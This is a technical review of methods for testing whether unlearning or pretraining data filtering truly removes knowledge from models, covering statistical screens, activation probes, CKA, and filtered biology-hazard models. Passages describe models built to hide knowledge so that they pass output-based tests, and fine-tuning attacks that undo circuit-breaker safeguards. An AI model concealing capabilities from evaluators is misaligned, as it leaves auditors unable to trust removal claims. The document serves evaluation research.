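change in loss = unlearned model's loss − starting model's loss

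The starting model knew none of the facts, so the subtraction corrects for some answers being easier to guess than others. General damage to the model affects both groups, so if unlearning has raised the loss on everything by one nat, the comparison stays the same. But if the model still knows the forgotten facts, their changes will be lower than those of the never-taught facts.

The test, a one-sided Mann–Whitney test, ranks all the changes from lowest to highest and calculates how likely the forgotten facts would be to rank so low by chance. Yang and Yeung call their version a *screen* because it can rule out a candidate but can't show that the candidate has returned to the state of a retrained model.

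The screen can't work at all without enough facts. With four forgotten facts and four comparison facts, there are 70 ways to arrange the two groups in a ranking. If the groups don't differ, each arrangement is equally likely, so even the most extreme one has a p-value of 1/70, or about 1.4%. This would be low enough for a single candidate at the usual 5% level. But a cell has up to 20 candidates, and testing each at 5% would produce about one false alarm per cell. The correction that Yang and Yeung use therefore requires the strongest result in a cell to have a p-value of at most 5% divided by 20, which is 1 in 400. The condition is:

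number of possible orderings ≥ number of candidates ÷ significance level

With four comparison facts there are only 70 orderings, fewer than the 400 the screen needed to exclude a candidate, however much that candidate remembered. It therefore excluded none of the 820, and someone unaware of this condition could have reported 820 successes. With 16 comparison facts there are 4,845 orderings, and the screen excluded 498 candidates. For 238 of those candidates, all four forgotten facts ranked below all 16 never-taught ones.

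Eight comparison facts would have been just enough, giving 495 orderings. Comparison facts are easy to add because the researchers only have to measure the models' losses on them, whereas adding forgotten facts would change the training. Meeting the condition only makes it possible to exclude a candidate. With four forgotten facts, the screen can still miss small amounts of remaining knowledge.

Yang and Yeung tested the screen on models whose state they already knew, using a group of phrasings they had set aside and used only once. The screen rejected the original model in all 45 cells and accepted the retrained model in 44, so it did well on both of the controls that an absence test needs. Passing the screen is still weak evidence of a match. The 322 candidates that passed had a median gap of 1.93 nats between forgotten and never-taught facts, and only 28% of them were equivalent to the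 never-learned level within 0.93 nats.

The screen also assumes that never-taught facts are as hard to guess as the forgotten facts would be for a retrained model. This is false for TOFU, where the retrained model had a loss of about 0.5 to 2 nats on the forgotten questions, because their style reveals part of the answer, and new questions that no model had learned had a loss of about 8 nats. The screen rejected every candidate. When retained data may reveal a forgotten fact, never-taught facts can't replace the retrained model, and Yang and Yeung recommend reporting the result as uncertified.

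### Thresholds that the retrained models failed

Yang and Yeung first combined the screen with two fixed requirements. A candidate's loss on the retained facts could not exceed 0.5 nats, and the candidate also had to pass a relearning check. For this check, they taught it the forgotten facts again and compared it with the original model. The KL divergence between the two models on retained facts and ordinary text could not exceed 0.5 nats. A successfully unlearned model should end up close to the original after relearning, while lasting damage would keep it away.

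Only 3 of the 820 candidates met all the requirements, but this is not strong evidence against unlearning, because only 1 of the 45 retrained models met them all, and those models had never seen the forget facts. Of the retrained models, 43 passed the screen, but only 11 met the requirement on retained facts and 7 passed the relearning check.

Even the original models met the requirement on retained facts in only 4 cells, although they had learned those facts and unlearned nothing. Their median loss was 1.20 nats, a probability of about 30%, while the threshold was about 61%. They also failed the relearning check in 31 cells, because further training on facts they had already learned moved them too far from their starting point. This drift generally grew with the number of training steps. At 15 steps it stayed below the threshold in three of the five families, but for OLMo-2 it was too large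 at every length tried. Without the retrained models, nobody could have told whether the unlearning methods or the thresholds caused the failures.

The revised standard sets its thresholds from the retrained and original models' scores, and allows for each family's retraining noise. It also requires the loss on forgotten facts to be close to the retrained model's, so a candidate can fail by forgetting too much. In 15 of the 45 cells, a total of 38 candidates passed. In those cells, the selected candidates were on average 0.80 nats from the retrained model on new phrasings, while the candidates that matched it best on familiar phrasings were 5.17 nats away. Yang and Yeung caution that the 0.80 is partly because the candidates were selected on that measure, but this doesn't explain why the usual comparison did so poorly.

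A drawback of using retraining noise as the tolerance is that noisier training makes the test easier to pass. Of the 38 successful candidates, 29 came from the Qwen family, which had by far the largest tolerance. When Yang and Yeung applied the smallest family tolerance, 0.82 nats, to every model, only 4 candidates passed. A developer who uses this approach would need enough retrained models to estimate the noise well, and should report how the result changes with a stricter tolerance.

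### What outputs alone can't establish

The 820 candidates came from methods that try to remove knowledge, but someone could also build a model to hide it. Yang and Yeung made several such models, which kept the forget facts intact. The screen detected one kind in 35 of 45 cells. Another kind passed all the revised output-based checks in 12 cells.

They argue that this weakness is general. Any test has a finite number of questions, and a model can answer all of them as a never-exposed model would and still have knowledge that other questions would reveal. They therefore claim only that their tests are useful for models produced by ordinary unlearning methods, and not for models designed to pass. The argument applies to testers who see only outputs and can assume nothing about how the model was made. Testers who can examine the weights, train the model further or verify its training process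 have more evidence to use.

### Recovering from false facts

Rezaei, Chandu and colleagues (2024), in *RESTOR*, asked whether unlearning can return a model that learned falsehoods to the state of one that never encountered them, including the knowledge the falsehoods displaced. They collected 1,051 facts about 50 famous people, of which Llama-3 8B answered 65.8% correctly. They then continued its pretraining on 3,000 generated passages containing false claims, such as that Nelson Mandela was born in the United States.

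The false facts alone lowered accuracy only to 61.5%. Accuracy fell much further when Rezaei and colleagues mixed in correct but unrelated facts, reaching 45.7% with four unrelated facts for each false one. The table shows the results of unlearning starting from this last model. The last three columns cover the questions that the clean model got right and the corrupted model got wrong.

| Method | Accuracy after unlearning | Correct answer restored | New wrong answer | False answer unchanged |
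|---|---|---|---|---|
| NPO | 63.4% | 73.4% | 20.2% | 6.4% |
| KL divergence | 42.0% | 39.2% | 49.7% | 11.1% |
| Gradient ascent | 35.3% | 21.3% | 66.3% | 12.4% |

All three methods removed at least 87% of the false answers, so a test that measured only this would show little difference between them. Comparing them with the clean model shows large differences. NPO recovered most of the lost accuracy without seeing any correct facts about these people, so the original knowledge must have remained in the weights. Gradient ascent mostly replaced one wrong answer with another and left the model worse than before.

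NPO restored well-known properties such as citizenship more often than causes of death or awards, which the clean model had known less reliably. In another experiment, Rezaei and colleagues replaced common names in ordinary Wikipedia passages with the names of five of the famous people, which gave the model a lot of miscellaneous false information about them. Accuracy on those five fell from 67.3% to 30.9%, and no method, including NPO, raised it above 32.4%.

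RESTOR's clean model is the model before it was trained on the corrupted passages, so the researchers did not have to retrain anything. This allowed them to use a model several times larger than any of Yang and Yeung's, but it also makes the test easier in one respect. The model learned nothing worth keeping after the corruption, so going back to the earlier model would have solved the problem completely. Rezaei and colleagues also restricted corruption and unlearning to the same small set of added weights, which may make the damage easier to reverse than it would be after ordinary training.

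In a follow-up, *Revisiting the Past*, Rezaei, Saberi and colleagues (2025) used a model saved earlier in training to help with unlearning. They fine-tuned it on the forget set, measured how its weights changed, and subtracted a scaled version of that change from the final model. This resembles task-vector negation, but they emphasize starting from a model not yet trained on the forget set, because a model already trained on it gives a less accurate estimate of the forget set's effect. On both TOFU and RESTOR, the resulting models were closer to models trained without the forget set than those produced by earlier methods. The technique could still work when the earlier model was saved hundreds of billions of tokens before the forget set appeared in training.

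## What probes find in models that never saw the data

A model may hold knowledge that never appears in its answers, so researchers also look for it in the activations. In image recognition, several groups have run the same probe on unlearned and retrained networks, and it usually does well on both. Of these comparisons, *Do Vision Models Truly Forget?* covers the widest range of data, with six image datasets and one text dataset.

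Its experiments imitate *vertical federated learning*, in which several organizations hold different parts of the data about the same cases. For example, two hospitals might each hold half of every scan. Each hospital runs its own network on its half and sends the activations to a partner, who has the labels and makes the final prediction. Leftover knowledge in the activations is a practical risk because the partner could train a probe on them, even if the final prediction is never the forgotten class.

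### The forgetting gap

For each dataset, the researchers trained a network on all the classes, used seven unlearning methods to remove one class, and trained another network from scratch without that class. They then froze each network's weights and trained a linear probe on the activations in its penultimate layer, the last one before the prediction. The probe has to decide whether an example belongs to the missing class, so guessing gives about 50%. They call its accuracy *linear probe recovery*, and compare the two networks:

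forgetting gap = linear probe recovery of the unlearned network − linear probe recovery of the retrained network

The table shows the retrained networks' probe scores. The paper gives no probe scores for the original networks, so the last column shows the nearest substitute, scores for the original networks after a little more training on the retained classes. That training barely changed their activations.

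| Data | Retrained | Fine-tuned original |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (photographs, 10 classes) | 82.8% | 90.4% |
| Brain scans | 79.8% | 91.8% |
| Chest X-rays | 79.2% | 96.2% |
| CIFAR-100 (photographs, 100 classes) | 73.2% | 78.8% |
| ModelNet (three-dimensional objects) | 72.4% | 78.2% |
| Yahoo Answers (text) | 53.7% | 60.6% |

On the chest X-rays, a method called Boundary Unlearning reduced the network's accuracy on the forgotten class to zero, but the probe still scored 94.7%. That is about 45 points above guessing but only about 15 points above the probe's score on the retrained network, so roughly two-thirds of what looks like retained knowledge also shows up in a network that never saw the class.

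Those 15 points are still strong evidence that the unlearning failed. The fine-tuned original is only 17 points above the retrained network, so Boundary Unlearning left about nine-tenths of the difference in place. Accuracy also understates differences near the top of the scale. If the activations for the two groups of X-rays formed round clouds of equal size, the best linear probe would have this accuracy:

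accuracy = Φ(distance ÷ 2)

Distance is the number of standard deviations between the centers of the clouds, and Φ is the share of a normal distribution below a given value. An accuracy of 79.2% corresponds to a distance of 1.6, and 94.7% to a distance of 3.2, twice as large. Real activations are less regular than this. But the paper also measures the separation between the groups without a probe, and that measure likewise implies a distance almost twice as large.

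*An Illusion of Unlearning?* shows how a network can stop predicting a class while keeping its information about that class. In experiments on CIFAR-10, seven unlearning methods were allowed to change only the weights of the final layer, which turns activations into a prediction. All seven reduced accuracy on the forgotten class to essentially zero, although the activations did not change.

### Why the floor is high, and when it disappears

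A network trained to tell trucks, birds and dogs apart learns features such as wheels, wings and fur, which also help to describe an airplane. The probe is trained on labeled pictures of airplanes, so it only has to find a combination of existing features that fits them. This property is useful to engineers because it lets them adapt a trained network to new tasks. In an absence test, it means that a probe can use the network's activations to separate a class the network never saw.

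A retrained network's score on the class it never saw depends on the class. When the researchers withheld each CIFAR-10 class in turn, the score ranged from 71.4% for cats to 87.4% for trucks. A score of 80% on an unlearned network would therefore be well above the retrained network's score for cats and well below it for trucks. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, retrained networks scored about 99% on the missing digit. An unlearned network could not score noticeably higher, so the researchers omitted MNIST from the comparison.

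The floor disappears if the forget set is a random 5% or 10% of the examples instead of a whole class. The probe then scores about 50% on the retrained network, because nothing in a picture shows whether someone later picked it for removal. But it also scores about 50% on the fine-tuned original and on every unlearned network. A tester who looked only at the unlearned network would think it had forgotten the pictures completely, but this probe can't detect memory of individual pictures. Membership inference attacks are better suited to detecting it.

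### Scores below the floor

After one unlearning method, the X-ray network had a probe score of 69.9%, 9.4 points below the retrained network's. But the method had also damaged the network's features, so they didn't separate any class well, including the missing one. Accuracy on the retained classes was 34.3%, compared with 92.8% after retraining.

Damage to a network can also lower its score to the floor, which looks like success. When Boundary Unlearning on CIFAR-10 went from one pass to 20, the forgetting gap shrank from 4.4 points to 0.6, but accuracy on the retained classes fell from 79.2% to 21.8%. Choosing the setting with the smallest gap would have meant choosing the most damaged network. A gap of 0.6 is also within the noise, since the retrained X-ray network's score varies by more than a point between the paper's experiments. *Do Vision Models Truly Forget?* therefore counts a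 difference in either direction as a failure to match retraining, and reports accuracy on the retained classes alongside the gap.

A low score doesn't always come from damage, though. *An Illusion of Unlearning?* proposes tying the final layer's weights for each class to the average activation for that class, so that an unlearning method can't succeed by adjusting the final layer alone. With one method, this reduced the probe's accuracy on the forgotten CIFAR-10 class to 31.2%, far below the retrained network's 77.4%, while the network still classified 91.8% of the retained examples correctly. The paper counts this as better than retraining, but for a deletion request it overshoots the retrained network's score. A developer who wants to remove a capability might welcome the lower score, but would first have to check that a different probe can't find the class. The network still predicted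 that class 12.9% of the time.

### How the design of the probe moves the floor

Three papers withheld one class of CIFAR-10 from the same type of network, ResNet-18, and found very different floors.

| Study | Method of reading the activations | Guessing | Original | Retrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Do Vision Models Truly Forget?* | Linear probe, missing class or not | 50% | not given | 82.8% |
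| *An Illusion of Unlearning?* | Linear probe, ten classes | 10% | 94.0% | 77.4% |
| *An Illusion of Unlearning?* | Nearest class average | 10% | 94.0% | 47.1% |
| *Erased, but Not Gone* | Linear probe, ten classes, brief training | 10% | 98.2% | 45.1% |

The number of possible answers explains some of the variation, since guessing is right half the time on a yes-or-no question and a tenth of the time with ten classes. It can't explain the 32-point gap between the two linear probes with ten classes, and neither paper isolates the cause. One possible cause is that *Erased, but Not Gone* trained its probe for only ten passes over the data, in small steps. A probe that stops early learns mainly the distinctions that already stand out, and retraining a network without a class doesn't push it to make that class stand out. The choice of class probably matters less, because scores in *An Illusion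 of Unlearning?* varied by only about five points from class to class.

The third row of the table is the most useful for someone designing a test. Its method assigns each picture to the class with the nearest average activation, without training a classifier. It does as well as the linear probe on the original network but 30 points worse on the retrained one, so the two controls are much further apart. A network unlearned with the SalUn method scores 15 points above the retrained network with the linear probe and 47 points above it with the nearest average. The network is the same in both cases, so the size of this gap means little unless we also know how far apart the two controls are.

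No single method of reading activations works best everywhere. When researchers withheld single classes of CIFAR-100, the linear probe averaged 85.2% on the retrained networks and 75.0% on the originals. The averages cover five classes, and the results varied a lot between them, so chance may have contributed to the gap. Either way, a test that scores higher on networks without the knowledge than on networks with it can't show whether unlearning worked.

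Replacing a linear probe with a small neural network can also change the result. On CIFAR-10, this raised the retrained network's score from 83.3% to 86.7% and lowered the Boundary Unlearning network's from 88.1% to 87.1%, so the gap shrank from 4.8 points to 0.4. On the X-rays, the gap shrank from 16.6 points to 11.8. *Do Vision Models Truly Forget?* describes the linear probe as a conservative measure of the information in the activations. That may be right for a single network, but the gap between two networks isn't necessarily conservative, because a stronger probe can raise the retrained network's score by more than the unlearned network's.

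### Comparing whole patterns of activations

A probe tests for one distinction at a time. *Centered kernel alignment* (CKA) compares two networks' activations as a whole, without labels. It takes one set of images and calculates, for each network, how similar the activations are for every pair of images. It then measures how well the two sets of similarities agree:

CKA = (K₁ · K₂) ÷ (‖K₁‖ × ‖K₂‖)

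K₁ and K₂ are the two tables of similarities, calculated after subtracting the average activation. The dot means multiplying matching entries and adding the results, and the bars give the overall size of a table. CKA is 1 if both networks arrange the images the same way, apart from rotation and scale, and close to 0 if the arrangements are unrelated.

Retrained networks are similar to the original network, so high similarity doesn't show that the knowledge is still there. In *Do Vision Models Truly Forget?*, the retrained networks' CKA with the original was about 0.98 or 0.99 on all five image datasets in the table. On CIFAR-10, the Boundary Unlearning network was less similar to the original (0.956) than the retrained one was (0.989). The researchers calculated CKA on a random sample of the data, most of which came from retained classes, and this probably hid differences on the forgotten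 data.

*Erased, but Not Gone* calculates CKA separately for pictures of the missing class and compares each network with ten retrained ones. On those pictures, the original network's CKA with the retrained networks averaged 0.58, compared with 0.92 on the retained classes. The retrained networks also differed from each other, with values mostly between 0.78 and 0.84. Another retrained network, not used to set this range, fell within it at 0.80. None of the seven unlearning methods produced a network within the range.

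One of those methods, SCRUB, nearly matched retraining on the linear probe, which scored 46.0% on its network and 45.1% on the retrained one. But its CKA was 0.52, lower than the original network's. SCRUB had made the missing class hard for that probe to find without reproducing what retraining does. A low CKA isn't evidence of retained knowledge, however. Another method damaged its network so badly that the activations no longer resembled any other network's, and its CKA was 0.02. CKA can show that an unlearned network differs from a retrained one, which matters for deletion requests, but it can't show that the difference is knowledge about the missing class.

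### A decoder trained on a language model's activations

A language model's last step is a decoder that turns activations into words. In *Do LLMs Really Forget?*, Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues (2026) trained a new decoder as a probe for each layer. Each decoder learned to answer 80% of the forget-set questions from that layer's activations and was tested on the other 20%. Because it writes free text, it could find knowledge that a classifier would miss. On TOFU, MUSE's news articles and the WMDP biology questions, the trained decoders generally recovered more knowledge than the unlearned models' own answers revealed. They also recovered a lot from a model unlearned with RMU, in which earlier linear probes had found little.

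Reisizadeh and colleagues support this with a proof that activations can carry any amount of information in a direction that the model's own decoder does not use. *Erased, but Not Gone* gives a similar proof for image classifiers. Both proofs show that a model could hold knowledge this way, but experiments are needed to show whether a particular model does.

The experiments compare only original and unlearned models. Without a model retrained without the data, nobody knows how much the new decoders would recover from a model that never saw it, but there are reasons to expect more than zero. For the one-billion-parameter model used with TOFU, each decoder has about 260 million weights, enough to learn a great deal from a few hundred answers. TOFU also asks many questions about each author. Unless the split kept all of an author's questions together, the decoder could learn from one answer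 that an author comes from Chile and use that to answer a question about the author's native language.

Another difficulty is that a model may be able to answer questions about real people from other text it was trained on. One of the paper's examples from MUSE is the question of what year Paul O'Grady hosted a stag party for Elton John and David Furnish. Three unlearned models gave wrong years, while decoders trained on one of their later layers gave the right one, 2005. But John and Furnish's civil partnership in December 2005 made headlines around the world and is almost certainly in the base model's pretraining text, so a model that had never read the article could have worked out the answer. MUSE's own retrained model still scored 33.1 on questions of this kind.

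The results are therefore reasonable evidence that a trained decoder can recover more from a model's activations than prompting the model can, but weak evidence about how much of that information comes from the forget set. TOFU and MUSE already use retrained models, so running the same decoders on those models would take little extra work. WMDP has no retrained model, so the comparison would need a model trained on filtered data instead.

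The missing control also makes it hard to judge the unlearning method that Reisizadeh and colleagues propose, which trains a model to defeat such decoders. On TOFU, the method lowered a score used in membership inference from −1.8 in the original model to −104.6, while the other methods stayed between −3 and −7. They treat lower scores as better, but a score that extreme more likely means that the forgotten text now stands out from text the model has never read. Gradient ascent failed MUSE's privacy test in the same way.

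### A sign of memorization in a network with random weights

In *Probe-Geometry Alignment*, Rupa and Andy (2026) looked for a general sign that a language model has memorized a passage. The small model Pythia-70M, for example, can recite the MIT software license almost word for word when given its opening. For each memorized passage, they wrote a control text in a similar style that the model can't recite. They trained a linear probe to tell the memorized passages from the controls, holding out one passage and its control for testing, so the probe can't succeed just by learning the words of one passage.

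Rupa and Andy also ran the procedure on two sets of control texts, neither of which the model had memorized. In the middle layers, the probe told these apart about 70% of the time in GPT-2 Medium and 80% in Mistral-7B, a much larger model. They subtract this baseline and attribute the remainder to memorization. Averaged over the layers, the remainder was between 19 and 35 percentage points in three pretrained models.

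They then repeated the test on a copy of Pythia-70M with random weights. The remainder was 0.188, compared with 0.323 for the trained model on the same passages, so more than half of the supposed sign of memorization appeared without any training. The control texts may be responsible, since a probe could learn to recognize that they have been rewritten. One of them, for example, replaces the license's grant of permission with "Permission is explicitly denied, under all conditions". Subtracting the baseline wouldn't correct for this, because both sets of control texts are rewritten and the memorized passages are not.

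The results for individual layers are more favorable to the method. In the random network, the remainder was highest in the first layer, at 0.327, and fell slightly below zero in the last. In the trained model, it peaked at 0.643 in the fourth layer. Training clearly adds something in the middle of the network, but what it adds may not be memorization. A trained model has also learned what ordinary legal English looks like, so its activations could distinguish a genuine license from an odd imitation even if that license had been missing from its training data. Only a model pretrained without these passages could settle this. Rupa and Andy present their test's not needing such a reference model as an advantage, but at 70 million parameters they could have trained one with fairly little compute.

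When Rupa and Andy trained a model so that the original probe could no longer find memorized passages, a new probe sometimes got nearly every answer wrong. A yes-or-no probe that is always wrong is as informative as one that is always right, because an auditor can reverse its answers, but the auditor might mistake its low accuracy for successful removal. Rupa and Andy therefore report the accuracy or 100% minus the accuracy, whichever is higher. This correction raises the score expected by chance, as does picking the best layer. With both in use on Pythia-70M, randomly shuffled labels produced a score above 92.9% one time in twenty, so even a score of 90% could be chance.

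### From image classes to facts

The floors measured for image classes are poor estimates for language models. A picture of an airplane contains everything needed to recognize an airplane, so any network with good general features gives a probe useful information. A question about where an author was born doesn't contain the answer. If someone made up the answer at random, the activations of a never-exposed model can't contain it either, and the floor should be close to guessing as long as the wording doesn't hint at the answer. This is one reason to calibrate such tests on fictitious people. For hazardous knowledge, the floor could be as high as for an image class, because much of that knowledge follows from ordinary chemistry or biology.

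The Yahoo Answers result, with a floor of only 53.7%, is weak evidence that text is less of a problem. The probe in that experiment had to recognize the topic of a question, and the network was small and classified only 57% of the retained examples correctly. A modern language model represents topics far better. A probe that separates virology from other text would probably do well on any competent model, including one that had read no virology, so a useful probe has to test whether the model can tell true statements about virology from false ones.

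Pretraining can further raise a probe's accuracy on the reference model. In one experiment, *An Illusion of Unlearning?* started from a network pretrained on ImageNet, a large general collection of photographs, and repeated only the fine-tuning, without the withheld class. A linear probe scored 97.7% on this "retrained" network and 98.2% on the original. ImageNet contains many pictures of the same kinds of animals and vehicles, so the retrained network had already seen the withheld class. Language-model studies that repeat only the fine-tuning run the same risk when the forget set is about real people or events.

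Withholding more data lowered the floor. In the networks trained from scratch, withholding three CIFAR-10 classes instead of one reduced the retrained score from 77.4% to 67.3%. On CIFAR-100, withholding two families of related classes instead of one class reduced it from 85.2% to 60.9%, while the original stayed near 75%. When closely related classes are also missing, a probe has fewer features it can use to detect a class. If language models behave the same way, a reference that lacks a whole subject should give a lower floor than one that lacks a few documents, but it will also lack more of the ordinary knowledge that the model under test is supposed to have.

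## Language models pretrained without hazardous text

In August 2025 two groups published experiments in which they filtered a whole subject out of language models' training text. O'Brien and colleagues, at EleutherAI, the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford, filtered out dual-use biology. In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic filtered out information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Both groups also trained matching unfiltered models for comparison.

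### The *Deep Ignorance* filter

Every *Deep Ignorance* model has 6.9 billion parameters and was trained on 550 billion tokens (words or word fragments). The first 500 billion came from about 410 million English web pages. The last 50 billion were used for *annealing*, a stage in which developers finish pretraining on higher-quality text. Half of the annealing text was additional web pages, and most of the rest was academic text and examples of questions and instructions. O'Brien and colleagues included more science than usual so that the unfiltered model would do well on WMDP's biology questions and the filter would have something to remove.

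O'Brien and colleagues built the filter from 15,231 scientific papers that WMDP's creators had labeled as related to biological weapons. A language model, Llama 3.3 70B, listed terms from each paper that rarely appear in general text, then checked that each term was relevant to biological risk. The researchers kept only terms that were common enough in the hazardous papers relative to general biology papers. The final list of 6,178 terms includes "filoviruses", the family that contains Ebola, but also "bioinformatics", "inactivated vaccine" and "microcephaly".

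The *strong filter* removed every document that contained two or more of these terms, which came to 8.42% of the pretraining documents and 9.36% of the annealing documents. The *weak filter* did the same during pretraining. During annealing, it passed the flagged documents to a classifier and removed only those that the classifier also flagged, which came to 4.96% of the annealing documents. The classifier was a small language model fine-tuned on about 198,000 labeled documents. O'Brien and colleagues cautiously set it to flag any document with a part that it rated more than about 1% likely to be hazardous. To reach 550 billion tokens despite the missing text, they trained the filtered models twice on a little of the remaining text.

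In a test on labeled documents, the word list caught 98% of the hazardous ones, but 56% of the documents it flagged were harmless. That share must be much higher on the web, where hazardous pages are rarer. When O'Brien and colleagues trained another model with the classifier's threshold at 50%, the filter removed only 0.94% of the pretraining documents, about a ninth of what the word list had flagged.

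The 98% is weak evidence of how much hazardous web text got through. Most of the hazardous documents in the test were scientific papers or rewritten versions of them. The rest were web pages that the word list had already flagged, so it could not miss any of those. A web page that explains a dangerous technique in everyday language might contain none of the listed terms, and the test can't measure how common such pages are.

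A stricter filter also removes more harmless text. *DETER* (2026) filtered out medical text, and the threshold with the best balance of errors would have left 15% of the medical documents in the corpus. Removing 99% of them meant that more than half of the removed documents weren't medical. Filtering individual tokens instead of whole documents, as in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026), may reduce this loss.

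### What the filtered models knew

O'Brien and colleagues measured hazardous knowledge with two tests. The multiple-choice test uses 868 WMDP biology questions and excludes those that other models could answer from the options alone. The *cloze* test uses 1,076 questions and hides the options. It compares the probabilities that the model gives to the four possible answers, adjusted for their length. Guessing gives 25% accuracy on both tests.

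The table also includes four general benchmarks. MMLU has exam questions on 57 subjects, PIQA tests common sense about physical objects, LAMBADA tests predicting the last word of a passage, and HellaSwag tests choosing the most plausible continuation of an everyday scene. The last row is for an unfiltered model with safeguards that O'Brien and colleagues added after pretraining.

| Model | Multiple choice | Cloze | MMLU | PIQA | LAMBADA | HellaSwag |
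|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 43.0% | 36.3% | 44.9% | 76.4% | 47.1% | 55.8% |
| Weak filter | 34.0% | 26.8% | 44.8% | 76.9% | 54.1% | 55.8% |
| Strong filter | 35.4% | 24.4% | 43.2% | 75.7% | 47.3% | 55.9% |
| Unfiltered, with safeguards | 27.4% | 24.4% | 42.7% | 76.2% | 51.9% | 54.9% |

On the cloze test, both filtered models score within the margin of error of 25%, the score expected from guessing, so they may have been guessing. The standard error is about 1.3 points. On the multiple-choice test, they score 9 or 10 points above guessing, which is too much for chance. The answer options probably help, because the same models show almost no knowledge without them.

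A lack of practice questions doesn't explain the lower scores. The filter may have removed such questions along with the hazardous biology, so O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned the unfiltered model and the weak-filter model on almost 99,000 multiple-choice documents, after removing any that the word list flagged. Both models gained about two points on the hazardous-biology questions, and the gap between them stayed at about ten points.

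They trained only one model with each combination of filters, so they have no direct measure of how much scores vary between training runs. But they tried all four combinations of strong and weak filtering in pretraining and annealing. Those four models scored between 34.0% and 36.8% on the multiple-choice test and between 24.4% and 26.8% on the cloze test. The unfiltered model beat the best of them by more than six points on the multiple-choice test and more than nine on the cloze test. These gaps are probably too large to be due to chance, although some of the four models appear to share a pretraining run.

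The model with the 50% threshold is further evidence that the missing hazardous text caused the drop. It scored 29.4% on the cloze test, according to the model card for EleutherAI's *deep-ignorance-unfiltered*. Its filter removed fewer than 1% of pretraining documents and about 2% of annealing documents, but lowered the score almost three-fifths as much as the strong filter, which removed several times as many. If a general shortage of biology text had caused the drop, the lighter filter should have had a much smaller effect.

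Scores on the general benchmarks changed little. MMLU fell by 1.7 points with the strong filter and by 0.1 with the weak one. The weak-filter model's average over the four benchmarks was 1.8 points higher than the unfiltered model's, but almost all of that came from LAMBADA. LAMBADA scores varied widely for reasons unrelated to filtering, as the unfiltered model's score fell from 63.0% to 47.1% during annealing. On the other three benchmarks together, the weak-filter model was about level with the unfiltered model and the strong-filter model was slightly worse.

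### Ignorance and suppression with the same score

The unfiltered model with safeguards was trained on all the hazardous text, yet it scored 24.4% on the cloze test, the same as the strong-filter model. On the multiple-choice test, it scored lower than either filtered model. A tester with only these scores would conclude that it had the least hazardous knowledge.

O'Brien and colleagues had given this model two kinds of extra training. *Circuit breaking* trains a model to scramble its activations on hazardous text and keep them unchanged on harmless text. *Latent adversarial training* makes the safeguard harder to defeat by disturbing activations during training in ways that bring out the unwanted behavior.

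They then fine-tuned the models on WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles that wasn't chosen for its biology. Circuit breaking quickly stopped working, with or without the adversarial training, and the circuit-broken models' hazardous-biology scores rose, while the filtered models' scores did not change. As in the RMU case, the answers were presumably still in the circuit-broken models' weights.

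In a stronger attack, O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned the models on hazardous papers. They made two passes through WMDP's collection of 24,453 papers, taking about 10,000 training steps and 305 million tokens. The longest earlier attack of this kind they list ran for 3,000 steps. They ran the attack four times on each model, updating all the weights in two runs and a small set of added weights in the other two. The model with circuit breaking alone returned to the unfiltered model's level after a small part of this training. The filtered models also improved but were still below that level at the end.

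They call this tamper resistance, and their companion post distinguishes it from robustness because they expect enough good data would eventually teach a filtered model anything. The attack took only about 17 hours on two graphics processors. O'Brien and colleagues argue that the data may be harder to get than the computing power, since WMDP's creators spent more than $200,000 on their datasets and questions. Researchers also dispute how much of the resistance comes from missing knowledge. *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (2026) found that rewriting the released weights without changing a model's outputs can erase or reverse the filtered models' advantage in a shorter attack.

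### Facts supplied in the prompt

O'Brien and colleagues tested whether filtered models could use hazardous facts they had never learned. They took 1,000 abstracts from the hazardous papers and had Claude 3.7 Sonnet write a multiple-choice question about each. They asked for questions that an expert could answer from memory and that a non-expert would find hard without the abstract but trivial with it. Each model answered the questions twice, once without the abstract (closed-book) and once with it in the prompt (open-book).

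The filtered models did little better than guessing without the abstracts, but when given the abstracts they did almost as well as the unfiltered model. This makes the closed-book result stronger evidence that they lacked the knowledge, because a model that was simply bad at reading biology, or at this type of question, would also have failed with the abstracts. The small remaining gap may be due to background knowledge that helped the unfiltered model make sense of the abstracts.

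Adding circuit breaking to a filtered model stopped it from answering the open-book questions, but no combination of defenses withstood an attack that fine-tuned the model and then supplied the abstracts. O'Brien and colleagues suggested in a footnote that a model with a search tool would add little, because people could use the search tool themselves. O'Brien (2026), the paper's lead author, has since rejected that argument, pointing out that AI agents now greatly speed up work even for people who already know how to do it. O'Brien also worries that the paper presented filtering too favorably, and now considers it insufficient on its own for open-weight models.

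### Anthropic's paired models

Chen, Tucker and colleagues at Anthropic started without labeled examples, so they generated their own. The harmful documents were answers to WMDP questions, written by a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet trained to help without refusing. The harmless ones were Claude's answers to chemistry and biology questions from MMLU. The researchers then compared several ways of scoring how harmful a document was, including matching it against a list of dangerous names, giving Claude a written definition of harmful content, and fine-tuning a much smaller language model on labeled examples.

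Claude did best, with an F1 score of 0.96. F1 combines the share of harmful documents caught with the share of flagged documents that are harmful, and a perfect score is 1. The small model scored 0.94 and was far cheaper, so Chen, Tucker and colleagues used it to scan the whole corpus. They also tried adding Claude as a second step. These two classifiers had done best on the labeled documents, but a model pretrained on text filtered by both did slightly better on harmful questions than one pretrained on unfiltered text. The team suspects that real web pages differ too much from the labeled documents, which the team had generated. A filter's accuracy on labeled examples is therefore not enough to show that a model trained on its output will lack hazardous knowledge.

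They chose the small model alone and removed every document that scored above a threshold. They started with a larger pool of text, so the filtered and unfiltered corpora contained the same number of examples. For models they describe only as medium-sized, filtering lowered accuracy on WMDP's multiple-choice questions from 33.7% to 30.8%.

A drop of 2.9 percentage points is about 9% of 33.7%, but Chen, Tucker and colleagues call it a 33% relative reduction. They first subtract the 25% that a model would get by guessing:

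share kept = (30.8 − 25) ÷ (33.7 − 25) = 5.8 ÷ 8.7 = 0.67

The filtered model lost one-third of the unfiltered model's advantage over guessing. Subtracting the accuracy expected from guessing makes sense, because otherwise a model that had lost all its knowledge would appear to have lost only about a quarter of it. But the subtraction also makes the result more sensitive to small errors. Each accuracy has a margin of 0.4 points, and if that margin is a standard error, the relative reduction could plausibly be between about 22% and 44%.

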